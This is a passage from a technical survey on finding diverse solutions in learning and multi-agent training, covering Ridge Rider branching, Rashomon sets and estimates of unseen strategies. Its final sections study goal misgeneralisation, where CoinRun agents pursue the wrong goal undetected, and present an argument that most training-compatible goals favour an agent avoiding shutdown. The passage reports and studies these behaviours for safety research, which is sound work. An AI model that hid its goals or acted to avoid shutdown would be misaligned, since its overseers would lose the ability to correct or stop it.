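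The GRR team built a two-parameter game of this kind by mixing matching pennies with a simplified prisoner's dilemma. In one solution both players cooperate, and in the other both choose at random. A Hopf bifurcation, in which a resting point gains or loses stability and a cycle appears around it, separates the two solutions. There is no saddle near the boundary between them, so branching from Ridge Rider's usual starting point does not find both.

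The paper uses "bifurcation" for any place where a small change in the starting parameters leads to a very different outcome. Only the starting point changes, while the losses and the optimiser stay the same. In Arjevani and Field's work, the problem itself changes gradually.

### Measuring how fast runs separate

Let $J_j$ be the matrix of derivatives of the optimiser's update at step $j$. For simultaneous gradient descent, it is $I-\alpha\hat H$. Multiplying a small gap between two runs by $J_j$ gives the gap one step later. For a direction $d$ of length 1, the truncated Lyapunov exponent over $k$ steps is

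$$\hat\lambda_k(\omega_0,d)=\frac1k\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\log\lVert J_j d\rVert^2,$$

where $\omega_0$ contains all players' starting parameters. The exponent is positive if the gap tends to grow and negative if it tends to shrink. This version follows the thesis of Lorraine (2023), *Scalable Nested Optimization for Deep Learning*, because the formula in the original paper adds $k+1$ terms but divides by $k$.

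For a one-dimensional example, take the loss $L(x)=x^4/4-x^2/2$, which has minima at −1 and 1 and a peak at 0. With a step size of 0.1, $J=1.1-0.3x^2$. Over ten steps of gradient descent:

| Starting point | Ten-step exponent | Gap between two nearby runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | grows 2.6 times |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | grows 2.4 times |
| 0.5 | −0.08 | shrinks to 68% |
| 1 | −0.45 | shrinks to 11% |

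Adjusting the starting point to increase the exponent moves the point from 0.5 to the boundary at 0. An exponent over infinitely many steps would not help, because every run that starts between 0 and 1 spends nearly all its steps close to 1. These runs would all have the same exponent, −0.45, so the gradient with respect to the starting point would be zero.

Two runs can end at the same point even when the exponent is positive. For example, runs that start on either side of 0.1 separate at first, but both end at 1.

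With more parameters, the algorithm searches for the direction $d$ with the largest exponent. To do this, the paper uses the largest eigenvalue of the average of $J_j^\top J_j$. For more than one step this is an approximation, because the logarithm of that eigenvalue is only an upper bound on the exponent.

### The algorithm

GRR works as follows:

1. Simulate $k$ training steps from a starting point and compute the largest exponent.
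2. Differentiate through those steps, move the starting point to increase the exponent, and repeat.
3. From the tuned starting point, take a step along each separating direction, once forwards and once backwards.
4. Continue each branch with an ordinary optimiser.
5. If a branch ends where nearby runs would still separate, branch again.

At a saddle of a single loss, gradient descent runs separate fastest along the eigenvector with the most negative curvature. Ridge Rider's choice of this eigenvector is therefore a special case of choosing the direction in which runs separate fastest.

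Branching in several directions requires a starting point from which runs separate in all of them. Maximising the sum of the exponents made runs separate very fast in a few directions but converge slowly in others. Maximising the smallest exponent made runs separate in all ten directions of the prisoner's dilemma described next.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each loses 1 in a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Each player loses 2 per round if both always defect, but only 1 if both play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

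The GRR team used two optimisers. One was simultaneous gradient descent, in which each agent treats the other as fixed. The other was LOLA, from Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. LOLA improves agent 1's return $V_1$ as it would be after the opponent's next learning step:

$$\max_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2),\qquad \Delta\theta_2=\eta\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2(\theta_1,\theta_2).$$

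The opponent's step depends on $\theta_1$, so agent 1 can gain by rewarding the opponent for cooperating. In matching pennies, the same calculation also moves the players towards the random policy. With both step sizes at 0.1, they get 2% closer to it with each step instead of 2% further away.

This table gives the lowest and highest values that each search found:

| Starting points | Optimiser | Player 1's loss | Player 1's chance of cooperating first |
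|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random | Gradient descent | 1.997 to 1.998 | 4% to 19% |
| 20 random | LOLA | 1.000 to 1.396 | 0% to 100% |
| 1 random, then branching | Gradient descent | 2.000 | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| 1 tuned, then branching (GRR) | Gradient descent | 1.000 to 2.000 | 0.3% to 99.9% |
| 1 tuned, then branching (GRR) | LOLA | 1.000 to 2.000 | 0.2% to 99.9% |

GRR followed at most 20 branches, so it had no more final runs than the random searches, but tuning its starting point took extra computation. Branching from an untuned starting point found only defection, so the tuning was essential.

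The exponent was not essential in this game. In an earlier workshop paper, *Using Bifurcations for Diversity in Differentiable Games*, Lorraine, Parker-Holder and colleagues branched from the saddle with the most random policy, as Ridge Rider does, and also found losses from 1.000 to 2.000. The two-parameter mixed game is the clearest case where the exponent is needed.

The table also does not report how many branches reached each outcome. It gives the range of each probability separately, so it does not show which probabilities belong to the same policy or how many of the cooperative policies are tit-for-tat.

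### How the optimiser affects which solutions appear

The losses from the two random searches do not overlap. Someone who used only gradient descent would conclude that the game leads to defection, while someone who used only LOLA on the same game would conclude that it leads mostly to cooperation.

But gradient descent did reach cooperation from GRR's tuned starting point, so random starting points may also lead there, only rarely. Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs with gradient descent and report an average reward of −1.98 with a standard deviation of 0.14. One cooperating pair and 49 defecting pairs would give these figures, although other mixtures could too. If one run in 50 cooperates, there is about a two-in-three chance that none of 20 random starts will.

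LOLA also uses information about the opponent's reward and learning that ordinary gradient descent lacks. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA can move away from stable points where gradient descent would stay. The two methods can therefore differ in where they are able to stop, as well as in which solution they reach first.

Even with a single loss, the optimiser can affect which solution a run reaches, and changing only the step size may be enough. In the one-dimensional example, a run that starts at 3.4 with a step size of 0.1 jumps over the peak to −0.19 and ends at −1. With a step size of 0.05, it stays to the right of the peak and ends at 1. The gradient at 3.4 is about 36, so the boundary between these outcomes is far from any point with zero gradient.

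*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with L-BFGS, a method that estimates curvature, and finds that they produce clearly separated sets of networks. The separation was greatest when L-BFGS continued to a much lower loss, so differences in training length may explain some of it. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) argues that researchers should judge optimisers by more than speed and design them to favour solutions with particular properties.

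Language models show a similar effect in social dilemmas. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) found that ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families play greedily in three games, including the iterated prisoner's dilemma. LOLA is impractical for models this large because its complexity grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the paper used Advantage Alignment, which encourages actions that help the opponent after the agent has done well and discourages them after it has done badly.

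With this method, a model with seven billion parameters scored an average of 2.96 per round in the prisoner's dilemma. When the team removed only the term that accounts for the opponent, the average fell to 1.0 and every run became greedy. This tests the learning rule more cleanly than the comparison with LOLA because the rest of the training stayed the same, though the test used only three seeds. The rule did not fully determine the outcome, since two of eight runs with Advantage Alignment still ended in greedy play.

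### Tests on larger networks

The prisoner's dilemma has only ten parameters, and the program calculates its returns exactly. Two other experiments used neural networks but didn't train them with reinforcement learning.

One experiment repeated Ridge Rider's test on handwritten digits to compare two ways of finding eigenvectors. GRR looks for the largest eigenvalues of $J$, which correspond to the most negative eigenvalues of the Hessian but are often easier to estimate. Most of the computation goes into Hessian-vector products. With 10,000 of them, following GRR's eigenvectors gave an accuracy of 19%, compared with 11% for Ridge Rider's. The accuracies were 89% and 83% with 100,000 products, and 93% and 91% with a million. Ordinary gradient descent easily reaches 100% on the training images. The experiment measures how much computation it takes to follow ridges, not how varied the resulting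 networks are.

The other experiment used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces artificial data and a discriminator learns to tell them from real data. Generators often reproduce only some of the clusters in the real data, so several different GANs together may cover more. The team tried six combinations of step size and scale of the initial parameters, with ten random starts each. From each start, it branched in the five fastest-separating directions and scored the five resulting GANs together by the log-probability of samples, where a less negative score is better:

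| Initial scale | Step size | Largest ten-step exponent | Score of the five GANs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.95 | −16,342 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6.49 | −13,691 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.05 | −46,659 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.85 | −12,321 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 6.57 | −10,846 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −0.01 | −23,459 |

For each step size, the scale with the largest exponent has the best score. This does not hold across step sizes, where a run with an exponent of 0.85 had a better score than one with an exponent of 6.49. The paper says that a large exponent aligns with the best group of GANs, while Lorraine's thesis says only that it "may align".

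The best single GAN in the best group scored −12,861, so the group did better than any of its members. This suggests that the members learned different parts of the data. However, the experiment did not include groups of five GANs trained from separate random starts, so the improvement may not come from branching. The experiment also measured exponents at random starting points without optimising them. Computing an exponent took fewer than 1,000 gradient evaluations, compared with about 50,000 to train five GANs, but Lorraine describes optimising the exponent at this scale as especially challenging.

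### Where the method can fail

GRR has no guarantees when training is noisy or does not converge. In the mixed game, LOLA circled one of the solutions without reaching it when its step was too large. Lorraine adds that the user has to tune the number of simulated steps, since too few may miss a boundary and too many make the exponent hard to optimise. It is also unclear how far to step from the tuned point to be sure of crossing the boundary.

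Later work on single-loss training suggests that there may also be no clean boundary to cross. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility* (2025) finds signs of a riddled basin in a network with four parameters. In such a basin, every starting point that leads to one outcome has others arbitrarily close to it that lead elsewhere. The paper measured how quickly runs move away from a symmetric set of parameters. The long-run exponent was −0.019, so runs eventually approach the set, but 28.9% of the exponents over 32 steps and 0.7% of those over 512 steps were positive, meaning that runs moved away for a time. In such a system, a search for large short-run exponents would find many candidates, and a small step from any of them could lead to either outcome.

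## From the solutions found to the policies training would produce

Finding a policy through search shows that the policy exists, but not that ordinary training could produce it. Ordinary training might also produce policies that the search never found.

### Solutions that exist but that training does not reach

Suppose a loss with one parameter has minima at 0 and 6, with a peak between them at 4. Each training run starts at a point drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then moves downhill in small steps. It ends at 6 only if it starts above 4, which happens about once in 32,000 runs. A search that starts at 5 finds the minimum at 6 immediately. Training that starts at 6 stays there, so the solution is stable, but someone who trains in the usual way will almost certainly never see it.

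A solution's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which training ends at that solution. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) suggests treating a basin's relative size as the likelihood that learning ends there. This works only if the measure of size accounts for where training usually starts. In the example, the basin of the minimum at 6 is infinitely wide, but only 0.003% of runs start in it. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) points out that proving training converges once it is close to a solution does not show which basin a run enters.

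Some searches change the starting point. Generalized Ridge Rider tunes it, so the cooperation it found in the prisoner's dilemma is little evidence of how often random starts lead there. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) show how much the start can matter in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They trained image classifiers on random labels first and then on the correct ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a network that began this way fitted every training image but classified only 56% of new images correctly. From a random start, the same network also fitted every training image and classified 85% of new ones correctly. When they added altered copies of the images and a penalty on large weights, the two starts led to almost the same accuracy (94.2% and 94.7%), so a solution that remains under one training procedure can disappear under another.

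Other searches change the objective. In the grid with the block, suppose a search with a diversity reward finds one policy that takes route B and another that takes route A but bumps into the edge twice on average. If training continues without the diversity reward, the bumps disappear because they lower the return. The route B policy doesn't change, so only that policy could be the result of ordinary training.

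The optimiser also matters. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) compares networks that people bred on Picbreeder with networks trained by gradient descent to draw the same pictures. Their internal workings were radically different, but the comparison covers only this toy domain. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), changing one weight in a Picbreeder network tends to alter the whole picture in a meaningful way, while in the other networks it produces incoherent changes.

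Even the learning rate can change which solutions are common. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies two agents that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and remember only the previous round. After each batch of rounds, an agent moves the values that guide its actions a fraction $\alpha$ (the learning rate) of the way towards its latest estimates. For some payoffs and discount factors, the game has two relevant equilibria, one where both players always defect and one where each cooperates only if both cooperated in the previous round.

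Changing $\alpha$ changes the sizes of the equilibria's basins, but not which strategies are equilibria. Depending on the differences between the agents' action values, a smaller $\alpha$ can make either cooperation or defection more frequent. Martucci and colleagues cite an earlier finding that random variation between batches roughly doubled the frequency of cooperation. Knowing all the equilibria is therefore not enough to predict which one training usually produces.

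### Solutions that a search misses

A search can also miss strategies that ordinary training finds. In two of the three football scenarios, RSPO found fewer strategies than ordinary training with new seeds. A failed search, like an empty archive cell, is therefore not enough to rule out a solution, which requires a proof or a complete search.

Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, carried out a complete search for decision trees, which classify an example through a series of yes-or-no questions. They call the set of all nearly optimal models the Rashomon set. The name comes from the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's term for how many different models can explain the same data about equally well.

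The objective is the share of training examples that a tree gets wrong, plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each leaf, which is an end point of the tree. The Rashomon set contains every tree $t$ with

$$\text{error}(t)+\lambda\cdot\text{leaves}(t)\le(1+\varepsilon)\cdot\text{best objective}.$$

With only ten features and at most four questions in a row, there are more than $9\times10^{20}$ possible trees. The program TreeFARMS rules out whole families of them at once. Suppose the best objective is 0.20, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, so the limit is 0.22. A partly built tree has four leaves, and the ones the program has settled misclassify 19% of all examples. Even if the rest of the tree makes no mistakes, its objective will be at least $0.19+4\times0.01=0.23$, so the program can discard this tree and every tree that extends it. It can often discard trees earlier when some examples have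 identical features but different labels, because no tree can classify all of those correctly.

The structure of trees helps in two other ways. The branches on either side of a question are separate problems, so the program can solve each one once and reuse the answer. The error takes only about as many values as there are training examples, so the program can group trees with the same objective and store their shared parts once. These savings matter because the sets can be very large, and one set for a dataset on criminal reoffending contained $10^{12}$ trees.

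On Monk2, a small benchmark, TreeFARMS found about $10^8$ near-optimal trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a method that samples trees found 488 distinct ones, and three methods that train trees on different subsets of the data found around 20,000. Most of the trees from these methods were not near-optimal. The methods also kept finding the same trees, which could have suggested that few others were left to find. Xin and colleagues say they could discover how little these methods had found only by listing every near-optimal tree.

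*From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an approximate search that needs far less time and memory and regularly recovers almost all of the set. Because the search is approximate, a missing tree may again be one that it overlooked.

Neural networks lack these shortcuts. Their parameters vary continuously, and fixing some of them generally gives no useful bound on how well the network can perform once the rest are chosen.

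### Complete lists for small decision problems

In a small environment, one can list every policy. The grid with the block has 13 cells in which the agent must choose one of four directions, so there are $4^{13}$, or about 67 million, policies that always make the same choice in the same cell. Only 17,408 of them reach the goal, and they use just two strategies. Route A accounts for 16,384 policies, which differ only in the seven cells that the route never visits. Route B accounts for the other 1,024, which differ only in the five cells that it never visits.

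In *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, Milani Fard and Pineau (2014) list sets of acceptable actions instead of individual policies. A Markov decision process is an environment in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. They wanted to let a user, such as a doctor choosing a treatment, pick among several good actions in each state. Whatever the user picks, the expected return from every state must be at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the best attainable.

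Allowing another action can never raise the worst possible return. So if a plan (a set of allowed actions for each state) fails the test, every plan that allows those actions and more also fails, and the search can skip them all. The running time still grows exponentially, but Milani Fard and Pineau consider the search practical for up to a few hundred state-action pairs.

Their algorithms look for the plan that offers the most choice, which can leave out near-optimal policies. Suppose an agent makes two decisions in a row, each worth at most 5. Taking the alternative action lowers the return by 0.4 at the first decision and by 0.2 at the second. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the return must be at least 9.5. Using one alternative gives 9.6 or 9.8, but using both gives 9.4. An acceptable plan can therefore allow the alternative at either decision but not at both, so it can't include all three near-optimal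 policies.

For environments in which the agent never returns to an earlier state, the paper proves that a faster search lists every plan found by a full search to which no more actions can be added. But the full search can itself miss such plans, because it starts from a cautious plan that is not always part of them, although the paper claims it is. In the example, the cautious plan allows both actions at the second choice, so a search that starts from it never considers the alternative at the first choice and misses the policy with a return of 9.6. Working backwards from the last choice and trying every set of actions would find all three policies.

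### Rashomon sets for policies

Gross and colleagues build Rashomon sets of policies that behave identically, so each set contains only one strategy. They report that when conditions changed, combining the policies in a set gave more robust behaviour than using one of them. Recent work on these sets does not offer a complete list of neural network policies.

*Auditing Near-Optimal Policies Can Be Exponentially Hard* (2026) uses the term for near-optimal policies with different occupancies, which is closer to the idea of alternative strategies. It measures the number of such policies to work out how many queries an auditor may need to check a policy without seeing inside it. It does not propose a way to find these policies.

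*List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts the different policies that a learning algorithm returns. In 500 runs on a small environment, an algorithm that always chose the action with the highest estimated value returned 168 different policies. With a tolerance of 0.03 for actions of nearly equal value, it returned 12. The environment was the same, so the difference came from how the algorithm chose between such actions.

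### What repeated runs reveal about unseen strategies

Independent training runs can be used to estimate how much they have missed. Suppose 100 runs show five strategies. Two strategies appear once each, one appears twice, and the other two appear in 60 and 36 runs. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next run shows a new strategy is

$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}=\frac{2}{100}=2\%,$$

where $f_1$ is the number of strategies seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of runs.

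This works because we can set aside each run in turn and compare it with the other 99. The run is new only if no other run had the same strategy, which is true for two of the 100 runs. *Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) uses this method to estimate the share of unseen species and notes that it requires no assumption about how common each species is.

The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound for the total number of strategies:

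$$\hat S=S_{\text{seen}}+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}=5+\frac{2^2}{2\times1}=7,$$

where $f_2$ is the number of strategies seen exactly twice. If many strategies appear once and few appear twice, there are probably more that have not appeared at all. The formula gives only a lower bound because strategies can be too rare to affect the counts. A thousand strategies that each occur in one run in a million would together account for only 0.1% of runs, and 100 runs would show none of them about 90% of the time.

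Both estimates are rough because so few rare strategies were found. A common correction for small counts replaces the last term of Chao1 with $f_1(f_1-1)/(2(f_2+1))$, which lowers the estimate from 7 to 5.5. If no strategy had appeared exactly once, Good–Turing would give a 0% chance of a new strategy, although 100 runs can easily miss one that occurs in 1% of runs.

Researchers who look for all the minima of a function face the same problem. *Machine-learning-based sampling method for exploring local energy minima of interstitial species* (2020) discusses a formula that predicts the total from the number of minima found, $w$, and the number of searches, $n$:

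$$\hat w=\frac{w(n-1)}{n-w-2}.$$

For five strategies found in 100 runs, this formula gives a predicted total of 5.3. The usual rule is to stop when the prediction is within 0.5 of the number found, so a researcher would stop here. In the paper's example of a crystal with six minima, a researcher following this rule would have missed at least one minimum in a third of trials. The formula also doesn't take into account how often each strategy appeared, so it would give the same answer if all five had appeared 20 times each.

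Software testers use Good–Turing in fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs to find faults. *STADS* (2018) reports that after 12 hours of fuzzing, the estimated chance that the next input would reveal new program behaviour was $7\times10^{-6}$, and after 24 hours it was about a tenth of that. The estimated chance of finding a new vulnerability can be no higher, since a new vulnerability would involve new behaviour. Likewise, in the example above, the estimated chance that the next training run shows a new harmful strategy is at most 2%.

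### Why these estimates do not work for an adaptive search

The Good–Turing and Chao1 estimators assume that every run has the same chance of producing a given strategy, regardless of what earlier runs produced. Ordinary training runs that differ only in their random seed meet this condition, but an adaptive search does not, because its earlier results affect where it samples next.

The search for weaknesses in the *NHL 26* goalie shows how misleading a Good–Turing estimate can be. RAID gives no reward for copying earlier agents, so each of its first ten runs produced a different strategy. The estimate would therefore be a 100% chance that the next run finds a new strategy. But when one search continued for 30 runs, most of the last eleven found no strategy good enough to record.

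Good–Turing does apply to the 20 ordinary runs. They produced only two strategies, each many times, so it estimates a 0% chance that the next ordinary run will produce a new one. Even if that were exactly right, it would not rule out other ways of scoring, since RAID found eight more. Similarly, a tree-learning method that keeps returning the same trees would have a low Good–Turing estimate even if TreeFARMS could list millions of others.

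Runs that start from the same pretrained model are independent only given that model, so estimates from them do not show which strategies would appear if the model were pretrained again with a different seed.

### How training compares with random sampling

The most direct estimate of how likely training is to reach a given solution is the share of runs that reach it. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) measured these shares for image classifiers by training between 10,000 and a million networks per experiment. In one experiment, networks learned to tell even digits from odd ones on 10,000 images, and each run stopped once the network classified all of them correctly. Two networks counted as the same solution if they gave the same answers on 100 other images. This allows $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible solutions, but a few tens of them accounted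 for 90% of the training runs.

Mingard and colleagues compared these frequencies with the chance of reaching each solution by drawing random parameters until a network fits all the training images. Drawing them would take far too long, so they approximated this chance with a mathematical model of very wide networks. For the common solutions, the two usually agreed to within a factor of ten. They concluded that the architecture mostly determines which solutions appear, and that the optimiser has a smaller effect.

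This supports the volume hypothesis. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes this as the idea that, apart from the loss, the kinds of network that training produces depend mainly on how much of the parameter space each kind occupies. In the grid, we can measure volume by counting policies. Among the 67 million policies, 94% of those that reach the goal take route A, because the shorter route leaves more cells where any action will do. An untrained agent that moves at random, however, arrives over the top 57% of the time. The share of training runs that end on route A need not match either number.

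Later results have been mixed. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random networks until they found ones that fitted a small training set. Making networks wider improved accuracy on new data only when they were trained with gradient descent, so the architecture could not explain the improvement. Making them deeper reduced accuracy with both gradient descent and random sampling.

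Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the amount of training data explains much of the disagreement. They studied networks whose weights can only be −1 or 1, and used a random walk to estimate how many of the networks that fit the training images reach each level of accuracy on new ones. For their basic network on handwritten digits, the results were:

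| Training images | Typical accuracy of a random network that fits them | Average accuracy after stochastic gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% |

The gap shrank between 30 and 300 images in all six combinations of network and dataset, but grew slightly in three of them between 300 and 600 images. The method also needs a lot of computing time, with one estimate taking 645 hours. Even with similar accuracy, random sampling and gradient descent may find different solutions, because two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different images.

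Theory also gives no general answer. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the volume hypothesis fails for a simple class of networks when they are wide compared with their depth. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) examines networks that were trained on extra data and also fit the original, smaller dataset. Training on the smaller dataset does not reach these networks, and the paper links this to the small volume they occupy.

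All these experiments concern networks that learn from fixed data. In reinforcement learning, the policy's actions determine the data it learns from, so the results may not carry over.

### A test that combines search and training

To find out which of a search's solutions ordinary training would produce, one could combine the methods in this section:

1. List as many solutions as possible, completely if the environment is small enough, and group them into strategies.
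2. Restart ordinary training, with the original reward and optimiser, from several points close to each solution. Record how often it keeps the same strategy.
3. Run ordinary training many times from its usual random starting points, and group the results by the same criterion.
4. Compare how often each strategy appears in steps 2 and 3.

| Training that starts near the solution | Training from the usual starting points | Interpretation |
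|---|---|---|
| Keeps the strategy | Sometimes reaches it | The share of runs estimates how often the setup produces it |
| Keeps the strategy | Never reaches it in $n$ runs | The strategy is stable, but probably appears in less than $3/n$ of runs |
| Abandons the strategy | Never reaches it | The solution exists, but there is little reason to expect it from this setup |
| Abandons the strategy | Sometimes reaches it | Training may stop before it leaves the strategy, or the restarts may have disturbed the policy too much |

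If step 3 shows a strategy that is not on the list, the search in step 1 was incomplete.

In Monster-Hunt, for example, one could restart ordinary training near the policies that chase the monster together and also train from 300 new seeds. If the restarted pairs kept chasing together but none of the 300 new runs learned to, the joint chase would be stable under ordinary training but would probably appear in less than 1% of new runs.

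The training settings used for the restarts in step 2 can affect which policy they reach. In the grid, a policy that has settled on route B will stay on it, but it may switch to route A if the restart resets exploration to its initial level. Some optimisers also keep a memory of earlier gradients or lower the step size over time. It would therefore be best to do separate restarts with the settings from the end of training and those from the beginning, and to report the results separately.

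Nobody appears to have run the full test on neural-network policies, though relevant results may exist under another name. Xin and colleagues compared a complete list of trees with the trees that ordinary methods find, but did not restart training near each one. Mingard and colleagues measured how often training reaches each solution, but did not list all the solutions that exist. Martucci and colleagues come closest, using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each agent has only a small, finite set of policies. This lets them identify every equilibrium, calculate bounds on the basins of the two that compete, and simulate learning to check those bounds.

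## Why different behaviour does not reveal different goals

Listing the strategies that training produces shows what the policies do, but not which goals they pursue. Here, a goal is a reward function that a policy's behaviour maximises. It may differ from the reward used in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use a similar notion in *Goal Misgeneralization*, where they call behaviour consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not the network represents the goal internally. They also note that the same behaviour can be consistent with several goals.

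Suppose the goal cell in the grid with the block holds a coin. Routes A and B are different strategies, but both policies may be heading for the coin. If so, an archive with both routes contains two ways of pursuing the same goal.

Agents with different goals can also behave identically. CoinRun is a computer game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level from left to right. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, an agent that seeks the coin can act exactly like one that seeks the end of the level, and the difference appears only when someone moves the coin.

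### The CoinRun experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents in this situation. The only reward was 10 for the coin. Training lasted 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, with the coin always next to a wall at the right-hand end. The team then put the coin in random places and tested the agents without further training. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue the wrong goal.

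An agent that ignores the coin will still often run into it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that kept moving right, with or without a jump, collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles.

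"Running to the end" could itself describe several goals, such as moving right or staying at the end wall. To distinguish these two, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so it was not trying to stay there. The critic, which estimates returns during training, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned to favour different things from the same reward.

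### Training-compatible goals

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training is optimal. Let $S_{\text{train}}$ be the states visited in training and $\pi(s)$ the action that the trained agent takes in state $s$. Then

$$G_T=\Big\{R:\ Q^*_R(s,\pi(s))=\max_a Q^*_R(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s\in S_{\text{train}}\Big\},$$

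where $Q^*_R(s,a)$ is the best expected return under reward $R$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

For an agent that plays CoinRun perfectly in training, this set contains a reward for reaching the coin, a reward for reaching the end, and every mixture that gives $10w$ for the coin and $10(1-w)$ for the end, with $w$ between 0 and 1. The agent reaches both at the same time in training, so it receives 10 whatever $w$ is.

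The set is large because many rewards make the same policy optimal. Some differences between rewards never matter. Multiplying every reward by 2 leaves the best policy unchanged, for example. So does adding a bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function of the state that is zero wherever an episode ends. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

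$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies optimal, so it always belongs to the set too.

Other rewards agree only in the situations that the agent has met, as with the coin and the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward from behaviour, faces both kinds of ambiguity. Only the second kind can lead to goal misgeneralisation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises the problem. It considers two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training environment but conflict elsewhere, and proves that a procedure that may return any capable agent that is optimal in training can return one with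 the wrong goal. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

Krakovna and Kramar estimate how often an agent would avoid shutdown in a new situation if every goal compatible with its training were equally likely. Suppose shutting down is best under some reward function. Swapping the shutdown state's reward with that of a state the agent can revisit makes continuing better, because the agent receives the shutdown reward only once but can collect the other repeatedly. If there are $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% for $n=9$. The argument assumes that rewards are not negative and that later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones.

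The swap must also leave the agent's behaviour in training optimal. Krakovna and Kramar argue that it does because it affects only states that training never visited. This holds only if no action available in training leads to those states, a condition they do not state. In the grid, for example, a reward of 100 in a cell that route A avoids would make route A a bad choice. The condition holds in CoinRun, where no action moves the coin. The assumption that all goals are equally likely is harder to defend, since the CoinRun agents consistently ran to the end across several seeds.

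The definition also assumes that training succeeded. A policy stuck on route B is not optimal under the reward that produced it, because route A has a higher return. The true reward is therefore missing from the policy's training-compatible set. An observer who assumed the policy was optimal might conclude that it values the bottom row.

### Why comparing behaviour cannot separate these goals

Suppose a coin-seeking policy and an end-seeking policy choose each action with the same probability in every training state. No descriptor of recorded behaviour, hand-made or learned, can then distinguish them, so they fall in the same archive cell, apart from random variation between episodes. If each cell holds only one solution, the archive keeps one policy and discards the other. Their expected returns are equal, so which policy it keeps, and therefore which goal, is a matter of chance.

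Diversity rewards do not help either, because the two policies have the same occupancy and a DIAYN discriminator cannot tell them apart better than chance. These rewards only encourage differences that are visible in training, such as higher jumps or longer pauses. An archive sorted by jump height and speed could therefore be full of policies that all run to the end of the level.

Ordinary training can produce policies that behave differently only outside training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in small mazes. In one experiment, 100 agents that differed only in their seed learned to reach a yellow line. When the test mazes contained a green line and a yellow gem instead, many agents preferred the line, others preferred the gem, and most stayed capable. Screen images represent yellow as a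 mixture of red and green, and the team thinks the agents had learned to detect the yellow line through different colour channels. In further tests, an agent's choice between a red and a green line explained 56% of the variation in its choice between a yellow gem and a red line.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If such agents appear once in every 512 runs, it would take about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Researchers would then still have to test the agents with the right pair of objects to detect the preference.

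### Can saddle branching separate them?

Ridge Rider compares directions in parameter space rather than behaviour, so it might seem to avoid the problem. But some changes to the parameters have no effect on behaviour in training. Let $v$ be a direction that leaves the training loss unchanged from every point near $\theta$. Then

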